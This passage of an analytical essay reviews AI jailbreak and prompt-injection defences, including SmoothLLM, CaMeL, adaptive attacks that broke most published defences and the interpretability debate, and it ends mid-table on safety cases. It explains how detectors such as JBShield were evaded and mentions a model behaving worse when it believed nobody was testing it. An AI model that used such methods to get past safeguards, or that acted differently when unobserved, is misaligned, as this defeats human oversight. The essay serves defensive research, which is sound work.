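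The theorem holds regardless of how the classifier works. Developers have to estimate p and q by sampling, so the certificate holds with high probability rather than with certainty. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, the method classified 49% of images correctly with a certificate covering alterations up to size 0.5. For alterations up to size 3, the figure was 12%. More noise gives larger certificates but makes images harder to recognise.

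### SmoothLLM

In *SMOOTHLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) adapted majority voting to defend against jailbreaks. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and collects the model's answers. A separate test judges whether each answer is harmful, and the system returns one that matches the majority judgement. The researchers had noticed that changing a tenth of the characters in an optimised suffix was often enough to stop it working.

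Their guarantee turns this observation into an assumption, which is that a suffix fails whenever at least k of its characters change and works otherwise. From k, the length of the prompt and the share of characters changed, they calculate α, the probability that one altered copy defeats the attack. With N copies, the probability that the vote defeats it is

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

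where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. If α = 0.8, ten copies raise the probability of a safe result from 80% to 99.4%. But if α = 0.2, they lower it from 20% to 3.3%, because the vote strengthens whichever result is already more common.

SmoothLLM cut the success rate of optimised suffixes from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. An adaptive version of the attack did no better. Against PAIR, an attack in which a language model writes fluent requests, SmoothLLM only about halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, but cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

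Fluent requests don't fit the assumption, because a sentence with a few wrong letters usually keeps its meaning. A fluent attack may therefore have no useful k. Cohen and colleagues can estimate p and q for a given image, but a developer using SmoothLLM can't measure k for an attack that nobody has seen yet.

Even a certificate without this assumption would offer little protection against rewording. A small change to an image usually leaves it looking the same, so a guarantee that covers small changes includes many of the alterations that shouldn't matter. In text, adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can keep the meaning and change nearly every character. To cover paraphrases, the noise would have to alter most of the prompt. Robey and colleagues found that at high noise levels the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words.

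### Explanations that leave the model out

CaMeL's control-flow integrity would hold even if an attacker dictated every word the quarantined model wrote, and Cohen and colleagues' smoothing theorem applies to any classifier. These explanations are dependable because they don't require anyone to understand how billions of weights process an email. For the same reason, they don't explain how a model recognises harm or decides to refuse. CaMeL's explanation is about the system around the model, and the smoothing certificate is about a narrow mathematical property of a vote.

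These defences become harder to explain wherever they rely on a model's judgement. CaMeL's planning model can write a program that lets a file's contents determine which tools are used, and Progent's rule-writing model can write rules that are too permissive. Developers can limit the damage with fixed policies, but then the agent can do less.

Jailbreaks are harder to prevent through system design because the user is the attacker and the harmful output is the answer itself. Software can check whether a payment is going to an approved account, but deciding whether a paragraph of chemistry would help someone make a weapon requires understanding the text, and developers still depend on trained models for that.

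## How often defences failed after publication, and what it cost

Defences that depend on a trained model have a poor record once someone seriously tries to break them. The longest record is for image classifiers, where success is easier to measure than for chatbots.

### Image classifiers

Adversarial examples are subtly altered images that fool classifiers. By 2017 researchers had proposed many ways to classify such images correctly, but most didn't work, so some researchers tried to detect the images and reject them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose any. An attacker who knew the detector could evade any of the ten. Five gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only with simple images.

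One of the ten detectors caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attack wasn't designed to evade it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the defended classifier directly, they succeeded every time, with alterations only about 10% larger. They concluded that the designers were wrong to assume that altered images differ from natural ones in some basic way.

A year later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model, and none came with a proof. Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which shows how a change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. Seven of the nine defences shared a weakness. They made the gradient useless or misleading, for instance by adding randomness,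 so standard attacks failed to find harmful alterations that still existed. With better attacks, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

This is a tested explanation of why the defences had seemed to work, and it gives testers warning signs. An attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one without it, so a worse result is a warning sign. This sign was present in the designers' own results for thermometer encoding, a defence that changes how an image's brightness is written as numbers. They had measured 80% accuracy against an attack with full access, but only 67% against altered images made for a different model. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 30%.

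Designers responded to such criticism by testing new defences against adaptive attacks: almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then took thirteen defences from leading conferences and, without needing new techniques, reduced the accuracy of every one below its published figure (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). Designers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. All the designers who replied agreed that the new attacks worked. Grade 2 support is evidently much weaker when a defence's designers are also its only attackers.

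### Language models

Defences against prompt injection have fared similarly. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of them on agents built from two small open models, using 100 test cases. The attacker had full access to the agent and the defence. Attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every combination of the two that was tested. One detector flagged 61% of ordinary injections, but only 1% of those optimised against both it and one of the agents.

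These rates were also higher than the original rates for agents with no defence, which were 56% and 9%. But the original rates came from ordinary attacks, and an optimised attack would presumably have done at least as well against an undefended agent, so the comparison doesn't show that the defences made agents more vulnerable.

Nasr and colleagues chose their twelve defences to cover a wide range of techniques. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. In the table, "rerun" marks the rates that Nasr and colleagues measured with AgentDojo's static attacks, using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. The designers reported the other earlier rates. RPO and Circuit Breakers defend against jailbreaks, which AgentDojo doesn't cover.

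| Defence | Why it was supposed to work | Earlier rate | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marking the trusted text keeps the model on the user's task | Near zero; 28% in rerun | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeating the user's task stops the model forgetting it | 21% in rerun | 95% |
| RPO | A safety prompt tuned against known attacks also blocks new ones | Not in rerun | 98% |
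| Circuit Breakers | Training on varied attacks carries over to new ones | Not in rerun | 100% |
| StruQ | As for Circuit Breakers | Near zero | Every case tried |
| MetaSecAlign | As for Circuit Breakers | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI | A separate classifier can recognise malicious text | 15% in rerun | 90% |
| PromptGuard | As for Protect AI | Near zero; 26% in rerun | 94% |
| Model Armor | As for Protect AI | 28% in rerun | 90% |
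| PIGuard | As for Protect AI | 0% in rerun | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Injected text will stop a test model from repeating a secret word | Near zero | Every case tried |
| MELON | If a tool call recurs without the user's request, injected text caused it | 0% in rerun | 89% |

Without any defence, the static attacks succeeded 30% of the time against Gemini and the adaptive search succeeded every time. Several of the defences therefore did little even against the static attacks. Of the defences tested on Gemini, only PIGuard clearly slowed the adaptive search, and it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

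The results for GPT-5 Mini are more worrying for anyone who relies on static tests. The static attacks never succeeded against this model, with or without a defence, so a defence that did nothing would have had a perfect static score. But the adaptive search beat the undefended model 75% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Together, the participants succeeded in all 29 scenarios that the automated search also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the participants, because hundreds of them might attempt a scenario that the search tried only once. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Individual people therefore aren't necessarily better attackers than the search, but a single automated run missed successful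 attacks in nearly a third of the scenarios.

### Why the counts are not a failure rate

Together, these five studies tested 52 defences and beat 50 of them, or 96%. This doesn't show that 96% of all defences fail, partly because some of the 52 are duplicates. Zhan and colleagues and Nasr and colleagues both tested a detector from the company Protect AI, and both tested repeating the user's task as a defence.

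The attackers also chose their targets. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios. Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defence they selected, whatever the result, but they chose defences to illustrate different ideas and kept only one where they expected several to fail in the same situations. The ICLR 2018 group is the closest to a fair sample, because Athalye and colleagues took every defence that met their criteria. Seven of those nine defences failed, or 78%, with a 95% interval from roughly 40% to 97%. The criteria excluded two defences with proofs. If those proofs hold, including both defences lowers the failure rate to seven out of eleven, or 64%.

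Publishing habits add to the bias. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) observe in *AutoAdvExBench* that researchers no longer regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, so attack papers tend to report many breaks at once. Someone who attacks a defence and fails has even less to publish. Carlini and colleagues searched ten years of papers for defences of image classifiers and found 1,652 candidates. They narrowed these to 211 that had public code and differed enough from one another, but could get only 46 to run. By their count, researchers have shown more than thirty published defences to be ineffective, about 2% of the candidates. Some of the candidates aren't defences and many are close variants of one another, but most have probably never faced a serious outside attack.

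The studies also differ in what they count as a broken defence. Tramèr and colleagues counted a defence as broken if its accuracy fell substantially below what was claimed, although most of their thirteen defences ended up no better than an undefended model. Nasr and colleagues' search could make up to 800 attempts at each scenario and needed only one to work. MELON is broken by that standard. But in the one scenario where human attackers tried to beat it, 11.1% of their submissions succeeded against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning, and only 0.4% succeeded with MELON. That doesn't guarantee safety, but it might be useful to a company that mostly faces casual attackers. MELON didn't help GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting, where the success rates were 1.9% without it and 2.4% with it.

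Nasr and colleagues assumed large budgets because they were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how much work it would take. But an attacker's success depends heavily on the number of attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), the attack success rate rose by 8 to 40 percentage points across four defences and two models once the attacker could try again. On one of the models, most of the rise remained even when the attacker never saw the responses. A defence counted as broken may therefore still give some protection to a service that can limit repeated attempts.

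Studies can also undercount failures, because a defence that survives may only have faced a weak attack. Nasr and colleagues expect that attacks with a larger budget would also often succeed against GPT-5 Mini.

### Which defences lasted

The best-known survivor is adversarial training, which searches for the most damaging alteration at every training step. Athalye and colleagues tested the version published by Madry and colleagues, which chooses the classifier's weights θ to minimise

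E[ max L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is an alteration and L measures the classifier's error. The maximum is over all alterations up to a fixed size, and E is the average over the training images.

Athalye and colleagues could not reduce this defence's robustness below the claimed level. It kept 47% accuracy on a standard set of small photographs when the attacker could change each pixel by about 3% of the brightness range. Four other defences fell to between 0% and 9% accuracy on the same photographs. The claim for a second defence, a variant of adversarial training, also held, but it was only for 16% accuracy against changes half as large.

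Adding another defence to adversarial training sometimes made models less robust. Thermometer encoding reached 80% accuracy under attack only when combined with adversarial training, and a later attack reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in other combinations. They traced it to the use of weak attacks during training, which doesn't make a model robust to stronger ones.

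Athalye and colleagues noted that adversarial training was difficult to use on large image collections and gave only limited protection against kinds of alteration that weren't in the training. Both limits remain. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the method still holds up in tests, but it scales poorly with model size, doesn't transfer to other kinds of attack and lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

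On the five-grade scale, this is still mostly observed robustness, because the formula defines the training objective but doesn't explain how the trained network resists an alteration. A defence can evidently last without a known mechanism. This one probably lasted partly because its designers stated which alterations it covered and tested it with a strong search for exactly those.

The better-explained defences have done better so far, but they have been tested far less. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes a system with a proven boundary that prevents untrusted text from authorising an action, and a separate, unproven defence that tries to stop injected instructions from influencing the model's answers. When attackers adapted to the system, the share of injections that the unproven defence stopped fell from 94% to 87%. None of their twelve attempts to authorise an action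 succeeded. Twelve failures alone would be compatible with a success rate as high as 22%, so most of the confidence in the boundary has to come from the proof.

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker refined its methods over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked the secrets it was guarding. The only defence that leaked nothing, over 15,000 attacks, was ordinary code that checked each answer before the user saw it. Presumably it helped that the developers knew in advance which secrets the code had to block.

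A partial explanation of a model's internals offers less protection. JBShield, a jailbreak detector, builds on research into how models represent harmful requests. It looks for two signals in the activations, one for toxic content and one for jailbreaks. Its designers reported an attack success rate of 0% in some settings, but Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, attacked it on Llama 3 8B with an average success rate of 46.2%. The signals may well be real, but JBShield raised the alarm only if both were strong, so an attack could get past it by weakening one of them.

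The diagnosis led to a repair. Derya and Sunar noticed that successful attacks left an unusual pattern across the model's layers and built a new detector for it. Their best attack on the new detector succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. That is a large improvement, but they designed both the detector and the attack on it, and they studied only optimised suffixes.

Narisetty and colleagues warn against overconfidence in defences that work outside the model. Progent held up in their own small adaptive test, but researchers have tested most of these defences mainly against fixed sets of attacks, and the earlier defences also looked strong in such tests.

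### What a passed test is worth

How much should a good test result raise confidence in a new defence? Let r be the share of new defences that are robust and w the share of weak defences that pass the test anyway. If robust defences always pass, Bayes' theorem gives

P(robust | pass) = r / (r + (1 − r)w)

As an invented example, suppose 10% of new defences are robust, and a static test passes all of those and 80% of the weak ones. Out of 1,000 defences, 100 robust ones and 720 weak ones pass. A defence that passes has a 100/820 chance of being robust, about 12%, which is barely more than the 10% before the test. If an adaptive test also passes every robust defence but only 5% of the weak ones, 45 weak ones pass, and the chance rises to 100/145, about 69%.

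| Share of weak defences that pass | If 10% are robust | If 30% are robust |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 30% |
| 80% | 12% | 35% |
| 50% | 18% | 46% |
| 5% | 69% | 90% |

The result depends heavily on w, the share of weak defences that pass the test, and w isn't necessarily low just because a test is called adaptive. Nearly all of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues beat had passed some kind of adaptive test by their designers. If half of all weak defences pass such tests, a pass raises the probability that a defence works only from 10% to 18%. The static attacks on GPT-5 Mini belong in the table's first row, because even the undefended model passed and a pass was therefore no evidence that a defence worked.

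Running more static tests wouldn't help much either. The formula can be applied again after a second test only if a weak defence's chance of passing that test doesn't depend on whether it passed the first. But collections of well-known attacks tend to overlap, so a defence tuned to block one will probably block much of another.

### What the failures cost

These studies document problems for developers and for anyone who trusted the original claims, but none estimates how much the failures harmed users.

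A developer who wrongly believes that a defence stops almost all attacks may let an agent read strangers' emails or make payments when it shouldn't. The developer may also give up a lot of usefulness for very little security. With Protect AI's detector, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of its ordinary tasks instead of 74%, and adaptive attacks still succeeded 90% of the time.

False assurance can also come from faulty scoring, so stronger attacks won't expose every case. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines how much credit a guardrail deserves for the refusals attributed to it. The guardrail's benefit was statistically significant in either three of four comparisons or none, depending only on which text the evaluation passed to the guardrail. The attack, prompts, guardrail and judge stayed the same.

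Another cost is repeated red-teaming, which means hiring people or building software to attack a system before real attackers do. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences they studied, so they had to tailor an attack to each one. If developers don't know why a defence works, they can't tell which later changes might undermine it, and the cautious course is to repeat the red-teaming after every update. A good explanation would let them concentrate on changes that affect the parts providing the protection. Automated attack tools are making each round cheaper, but real attackers can use them too.

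Developers who don't know why a defence works also can't predict whether it will work on the next model. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, Spotlighting reduced the success rate of the adaptive search from 75% to 47% on GPT-5 Mini, but only from 100% to 99% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) tested a defence that paraphrases each request before the model answers it. The attack success rate fell from 45% to 5% on Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral 7B. This is weak evidence, since they used only 20 prompts per model and the rise on Mistral amounts to two more successes. Their automated judge also counted some refusals as successful attacks.

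Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, count fine-tuning, which trains a defence into the model itself, among the most common types of defence. They point out that every model needs its own fine-tuning, which takes computing power, expertise and data. After a developer replaces a model, the old test results apply to weights that are no longer in use.

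## Whether safety decisions need mechanisms

Researchers disagree about how much safety decisions should wait for an explanation of why a defence works. One such decision is whether to trust an old defence on a new model. Most of the argument is about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network into parts and steps that people can follow.

### The case for requiring mechanisms

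In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei pointed out that there are a huge number of ways to jailbreak a model and that people can discover each one only by trying it. He argued that if researchers could see inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has.

He thinks behaviour is especially poor evidence about deception. Testing a model for deceit is a bit like asking someone whether he is a terrorist, in that the answer may be informative but nobody should rely on it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei cited an experiment like the one on Sonnet 4.5, in which a model behaved worse after researchers made it believe that nobody was testing it.

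The same essay argues that knowing how a model works would, in principle, let people deduce what it will do in situations they can't test. A watch may tick normally a month before it breaks, but someone who opens it can see the worn part. Barez and colleagues make a related point in their 2026 survey of the field. Two models can give identical answers in a test even though one relies on features that hold up elsewhere and the other relies on a shortcut. Only a causal explanation of those answers can distinguish the models before the shortcut fails, or indicate which old results still apply after an update.

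Amodei's practical proposals were more modest than the argument suggests. He hoped for a kind of brain scan for models within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. But he opposed making such scans compulsory at this stage, because it wasn't clear what a law should require companies to do. Anthropic had by then found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, which would mean the company had found at most about 3% of them.

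### What reverse engineering has delivered

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied a month later in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that more than a decade of interpretability work has produced almost no practical benefit. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classifier's decision, barely changed when researchers set some of the classifier's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but it responded to different kinds when researchers tried another dataset. In 2023 DeepMind researchers spent months finding the neurons involved in one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. When they slightly changed the task's format, those neurons accounted for less of the model's performance.

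In March 2025, after disappointing results, Google DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which describe activations as combinations of a few features. The autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline, a linear probe, at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Anthropic later built linear probes into its filters. Looking inside a model can evidently be useful even when it explains very little about how the model works.

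Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that full reverse engineering is possible. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, but a person can keep only about a paragraph of explanation in mind. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, the model could probably have been far smaller. A short explanation must therefore leave out unusual cases, which are often the risky ones.

The refusal direction is a useful check on this argument. In a typical model with eight billion weights, it consists of about 4,000 numbers. This description is about two million times smaller than the model, yet it correctly predicts that removing the direction will stop most refusals. But it leaves out the other directions that control refusal and the cases in which removing this one isn't enough. Attackers look for these exceptions, so leaving them out matters more in security than in most sciences.

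The compression argument is much weaker against an explanation of a single defence. Nobody has to summarise a whole model to explain why CaMeL's agent can't add a tool call, or why a model can't reveal facts that developers left out of its training data.

Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study models from the top down, as meteorologists study the weather without tracing every molecule. They favour representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them. They report that it has helped models unlearn dangerous concepts and resist attacks, and conclude that safety research can make significant progress without mechanisms.

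The record of this approach gives reason for doubt. Hendrycks co-wrote the papers that introduced RMU and Circuit Breakers, two methods that work on representations and that both failed under later attacks. The designers could change a pattern in the activations, but they didn't know what else in the model could produce the harmful answer. Neuron-by-neuron analysis might not have revealed this either, but working at a higher level didn't remove the need to know why an intervention works and what could defeat it.

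### One layer among several

Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025) that he used to see the field as the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. The reasoning was that a deceptive model could say whatever its testers wanted to hear, but would find it much harder to fake its internal processing. He now thinks this argument applies a stricter standard to behavioural tests than to interpretability. Current tools miss features spread over many neurons, and researchers have no known right answers to check their explanations against. A capable model might also learn to compute in ways that the tools can't read.

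Proving that something is absent is particularly hard. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no mechanism for deception. Suppose there was a 10% chance beforehand that the model had one. Suppose also that it was equally likely to be anywhere in the model, and that the team would have recognised it. After the search, the chance is

(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 7%

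It would be about 1% with 90% coverage, but the field is far from reaching that coverage. One researcher who replied to Nanda's post knew of no explanation that accounted for more than roughly 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it addressed.

A weak search can still be worth doing. If a behavioural test would catch half of all deceptive models, passing it lowers the chance that a model is deceptive from 10% to about 5%. Also passing the 30% search lowers it to just under 4%, provided the two tend to miss different models. Nanda now sees interpretability as one imperfect layer among several, most useful where its errors don't overlap with those of the others.

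*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Nanda's team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and towards work that it can check on concrete tasks. One influence was Anthropic's research on Claude Sonnet's ability to recognise tests, in which simply steering the activations worked better than more complex methods.

Amodei and Nanda both treat interpretability as one safeguard among several. Amodei's 2026 essay places it alongside training, monitoring and legislation. The two differ mainly over how reliable interpretability can become.

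We don't yet know whether mechanistic understanding makes models safer. Barez and colleagues observe that many studies assume it does, and they call this assumption "largely untested". In one of the few direct comparisons they cite, AI agents that audit other models gained no clear benefit from current mechanistic tools, such as activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Amodei gives a more hopeful example, in which one team at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model and other teams looked for it. Several found it, and some of those made good use of interpretability tools, though this doesn't show that they needed them.

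### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors have long faced a similar choice. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for about half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Withholding these drugs until someone could explain them would have left many patients in pain or distress.

Plausible theories have sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that this was wrong. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although their developers usually have some theory of why they should work.

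The standard example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). A heart attack often causes extra heartbeats, which can lead to a fatal rhythm, so drugs that suppress the extra beats ought to save lives. CAST began testing this in 1987. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* recounts that the trial assigned 755 patients to one of two such drugs, encainide or flecainide, and 743 to a placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial early, after an average of ten months, because patients on the drugs had 2.5 times the placebo group's risk of death (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5). The drugs had suppressed the extra beats as intended, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*. A follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early, in 1992, because of excess deaths.

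CAST is a strong argument against trusting an explanation with an untested step. The explanation was that the drugs suppress extra heartbeats and that suppressing them prevents deaths, but doctors had good evidence only for the first step. A developer would make the same mistake by showing that training strengthens some internal signal of harm and assuming that attacks will therefore fail, so this wouldn't count as explained robustness.

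Philosophers disagree about what else follows from the case. Jeremy Howick uses it to argue that statistical evidence is better than mechanistic evidence in medicine. Bennett Holman replies that the drug industry's financial interests badly distorted the research, so we can't use the case to decide which kind of evidence is better. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* sets out both arguments. Holman's point also applies to AI, where developers often pay for both the tests and the explanations of their defences.

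A remedy that works for unknown reasons can become less reliable when someone changes it. Sailors knew that citrus fruit prevented scurvy long before anyone had heard of vitamin C. In the nineteenth century the Royal Navy switched from lemons to limes, which contain much less of the vitamin, and the remedy became less reliable. Nobody could have predicted this from the earlier successes alone, because the fruits seemed alike in the ways that people thought mattered. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* compares the histories of vitamin C and lithium, and concludes that trusting a treatment requires evidence from trials and, in many cases, an explanation too.

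CAST showed that the drugs it tested harmed a certain group of patients, but not which other patients were similar enough to be at risk. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticizes doctors for extending the trial's warning about flecainide to forms of heart disease it hadn't studied, often without supporting data.

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson advise the health sciences to base causal claims on evidence of both correlation and mechanism, as *Causal Pluralism in Medicine and its Implications for Clinical Practice* reports. *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* (2026) explains the reasoning behind this advice, which is often called the Russo–Williamson thesis. Two things may be correlated because one causes the other, but also because of biased selection, a hidden common cause or chance. Evidence of a mechanism helps to rule out these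 other explanations.

Testers can usually tell fairly easily whether an AI defence caused a difference in results, even without knowing its mechanism, because they can run the same attacks on the same model with and without it. It is harder to know whether the result will carry over to new attacks and new models. Angus Deaton and Nancy Cartwright have raised a similar concern about medicine and public policy. *Causal Evidence and Dispositions in Medicine and Public Health* notes that they argue against relying mainly on randomised trials, partly because a trial can't by itself establish where else its result will hold.

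### Where the comparison breaks down

Randomised trials are useful because later patients usually resemble those in the trial and most diseases don't change in response to the treatment. But attackers can read about a defence and design a way around it.

Infectious diseases are a partial exception. Austin Bradford Hill designed the first modern randomised trial, which tested streptomycin against tuberculosis. The results were positive, but he didn't think they showed the drug was effective, because he knew how bacteria develop resistance to it. *Protocol*, a plan for a review of research on face masks, describes this as an example of a mechanism undermining a good trial result. Unlike bacteria, which evolve by chance and selection, attackers can plan. A jailbreak also works on every copy of a model as soon as someone shares it.

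Drug trials usually keep patients from knowing whether they are getting the drug or the placebo, so that their expectations don't affect the result. Safety tests have a similar problem when a model recognises that it is being tested, because it may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Developers can try to prevent this by making tests more realistic, or by suppressing the features involved in recognition, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing those features requires at least some knowledge of what happens inside the model.

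Doctors prescribe the same lithium they did fifty years ago, so evidence about its effects keeps accumulating. A language model may be obsolete within months, before anyone can gather comparable evidence for a defence whose mechanism is unknown.

On the other hand, mechanisms should be easier to study in models than in patients, because researchers can read and change any activation and repeat an experiment exactly. Even so, Barez and colleagues report that one method for tracing features across layers can take thousands of hours of processor time for a model with nine billion weights, which is small by current standards.

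For ordinary mistakes, such as an agent deleting the wrong file, an unexplained defence with a good record seems acceptable, just as doctors prescribe lithium without fully knowing how it works. Users aren't trying to cause these mistakes, so a developer can sample real tasks, count the mistakes and keep counting after release. Mechanisms matter more when someone is trying to make the model fail, or when the model may behave differently in tests, because past counts are then a poor guide to future failures.

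### Do explanations predict failures better than strong tests?

Much of the dispute would disappear if people knew whether explanations predict failures that good testing misses. The evidence so far differs by type of defence. Researchers found CaMeL's weakness in multi-agent systems by examining its assumptions, then confirmed it with attacks. For defences trained into a model, adaptive attackers found most of the known failures, and explanations usually came afterwards. The work of Wei and colleagues is a partial exception, because they designed successful jailbreaks from a theory of why refusals fail, but the theory didn't predict which attacks would work best.

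A forecasting contest could test whether studying models' internals helps predict which defences will fail. One team would get a set of defences and a fixed budget for adaptive attacks. A second team would get the same defences and total budget, but could spend part of the budget on studying the models' internals. Both teams would then predict in writing which new types of attack would succeed and which defences would still work after the developer updated the model. Independent attackers would test the predictions.

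The contest would have to be fairly large. If the testing team gets 65% of its forecasts right and the other team 80%, each would need to make about 140 independent forecasts for the contest to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Ten defences with fourteen types of attack each would produce that many, but these forecasts wouldn't be fully independent, because a team that misunderstood a defence could get all fourteen forecasts about it wrong. More defences with fewer forecasts about each would be better.

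If the second team did no better, requiring explanations of such defences would cost money without improving decisions, and developers should spend that money on stronger attacks instead. If the second team did better mainly on the updated models, explanations would be most useful for deciding when to repeat old tests. Researchers should report the results separately for defences inside and outside the model, since an average could hide a large difference between them.

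### Do partial explanations breed false confidence?

The other disagreement is about how explanations affect the people who make safety decisions. A correct but incomplete explanation can make a decision worse if it leads them to overlook what it leaves out. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite the psychologist Bob Rehder, who has argued that explaining things encourages learners to look for general patterns and can cause them to miss exceptions.

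Even careful explanations of very simple networks have turned out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe networks trained to do a kind of abstract algebra. One team published an account of the algorithm the networks had learned in 2023. A second team argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and proposed a different one, and in 2025 a third team showed that both had left something out. Frontier models are far more complicated than these networks. To limit overconfidence, Barez and colleagues want researchers to state how much of a model they examined and to phrase their conclusions accordingly.

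But a clean test result can mislead people too, since many near-zero attack success rates later failed to hold up. The useful comparison is therefore between decisions made with the test results alone and those made with the same results plus an explanation.

A randomised experiment could easily test this. Safety reviewers would read the test results for a series of defences and estimate the chance that each one would survive a strong adaptive attack. They would be randomly assigned to four groups. The first would see only the results. The second would also see a partial explanation, and the third would see that explanation with a statement of what it leaves out. The fourth would see the results with a plausible but false explanation of the same length, as a placebo.

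The experimenters would need to know in advance which defences fail. They would have to build their own, some sound and some with a hidden weakness, because attackers have broken nearly all the well-known published defences and reviewers might recognise them.

A good explanation should raise reviewers' estimates more for the sound defences than for the weak ones. If it raised both equally, it would make reviewers more confident without helping them tell the two apart. If the false explanation did the same, reviewers would be responding merely to being given an explanation. Results from the group that also saw what the explanation leaves out would show whether the remedy Barez and colleagues propose is enough. If it isn't, reviewers could record an estimate based on the attack results before reading any explanation, so that others could see how much the explanation changed it.

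## What explanation a safety case should require

Anyone deciding whether to release a model has to weigh test results, explanations and doubts together. A safety case sets out the reasoning behind the decision so that others can check it. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks.

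### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of a safety case as claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement about a system that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes facts, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. The main claim usually divides into smaller ones, which may divide again until evidence can support each directly.

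Suppose a company claims that its email agent can't pay a stranger. It might support this with two smaller claims: the agent's payment tool pays only recipients on an approved list, and the list contains no strangers. Engineers can inspect the code and the list. But both smaller claims could be true and the main one false if the agent can also send money through another tool. The argument also needs the claim that there is no other way to pay, which *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) calls a side claim. The paper recommends making each step deductive where possible, so that the main claim must be true if the smaller ones are, and having developers mark any other step as a gap.

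*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments for an AI system's safety into four kinds and illustrates them with reasons why a robber won't steal a diamond.

| Argument | The robber | The AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Is an infant | Couldn't cause a catastrophe even without restrictions |
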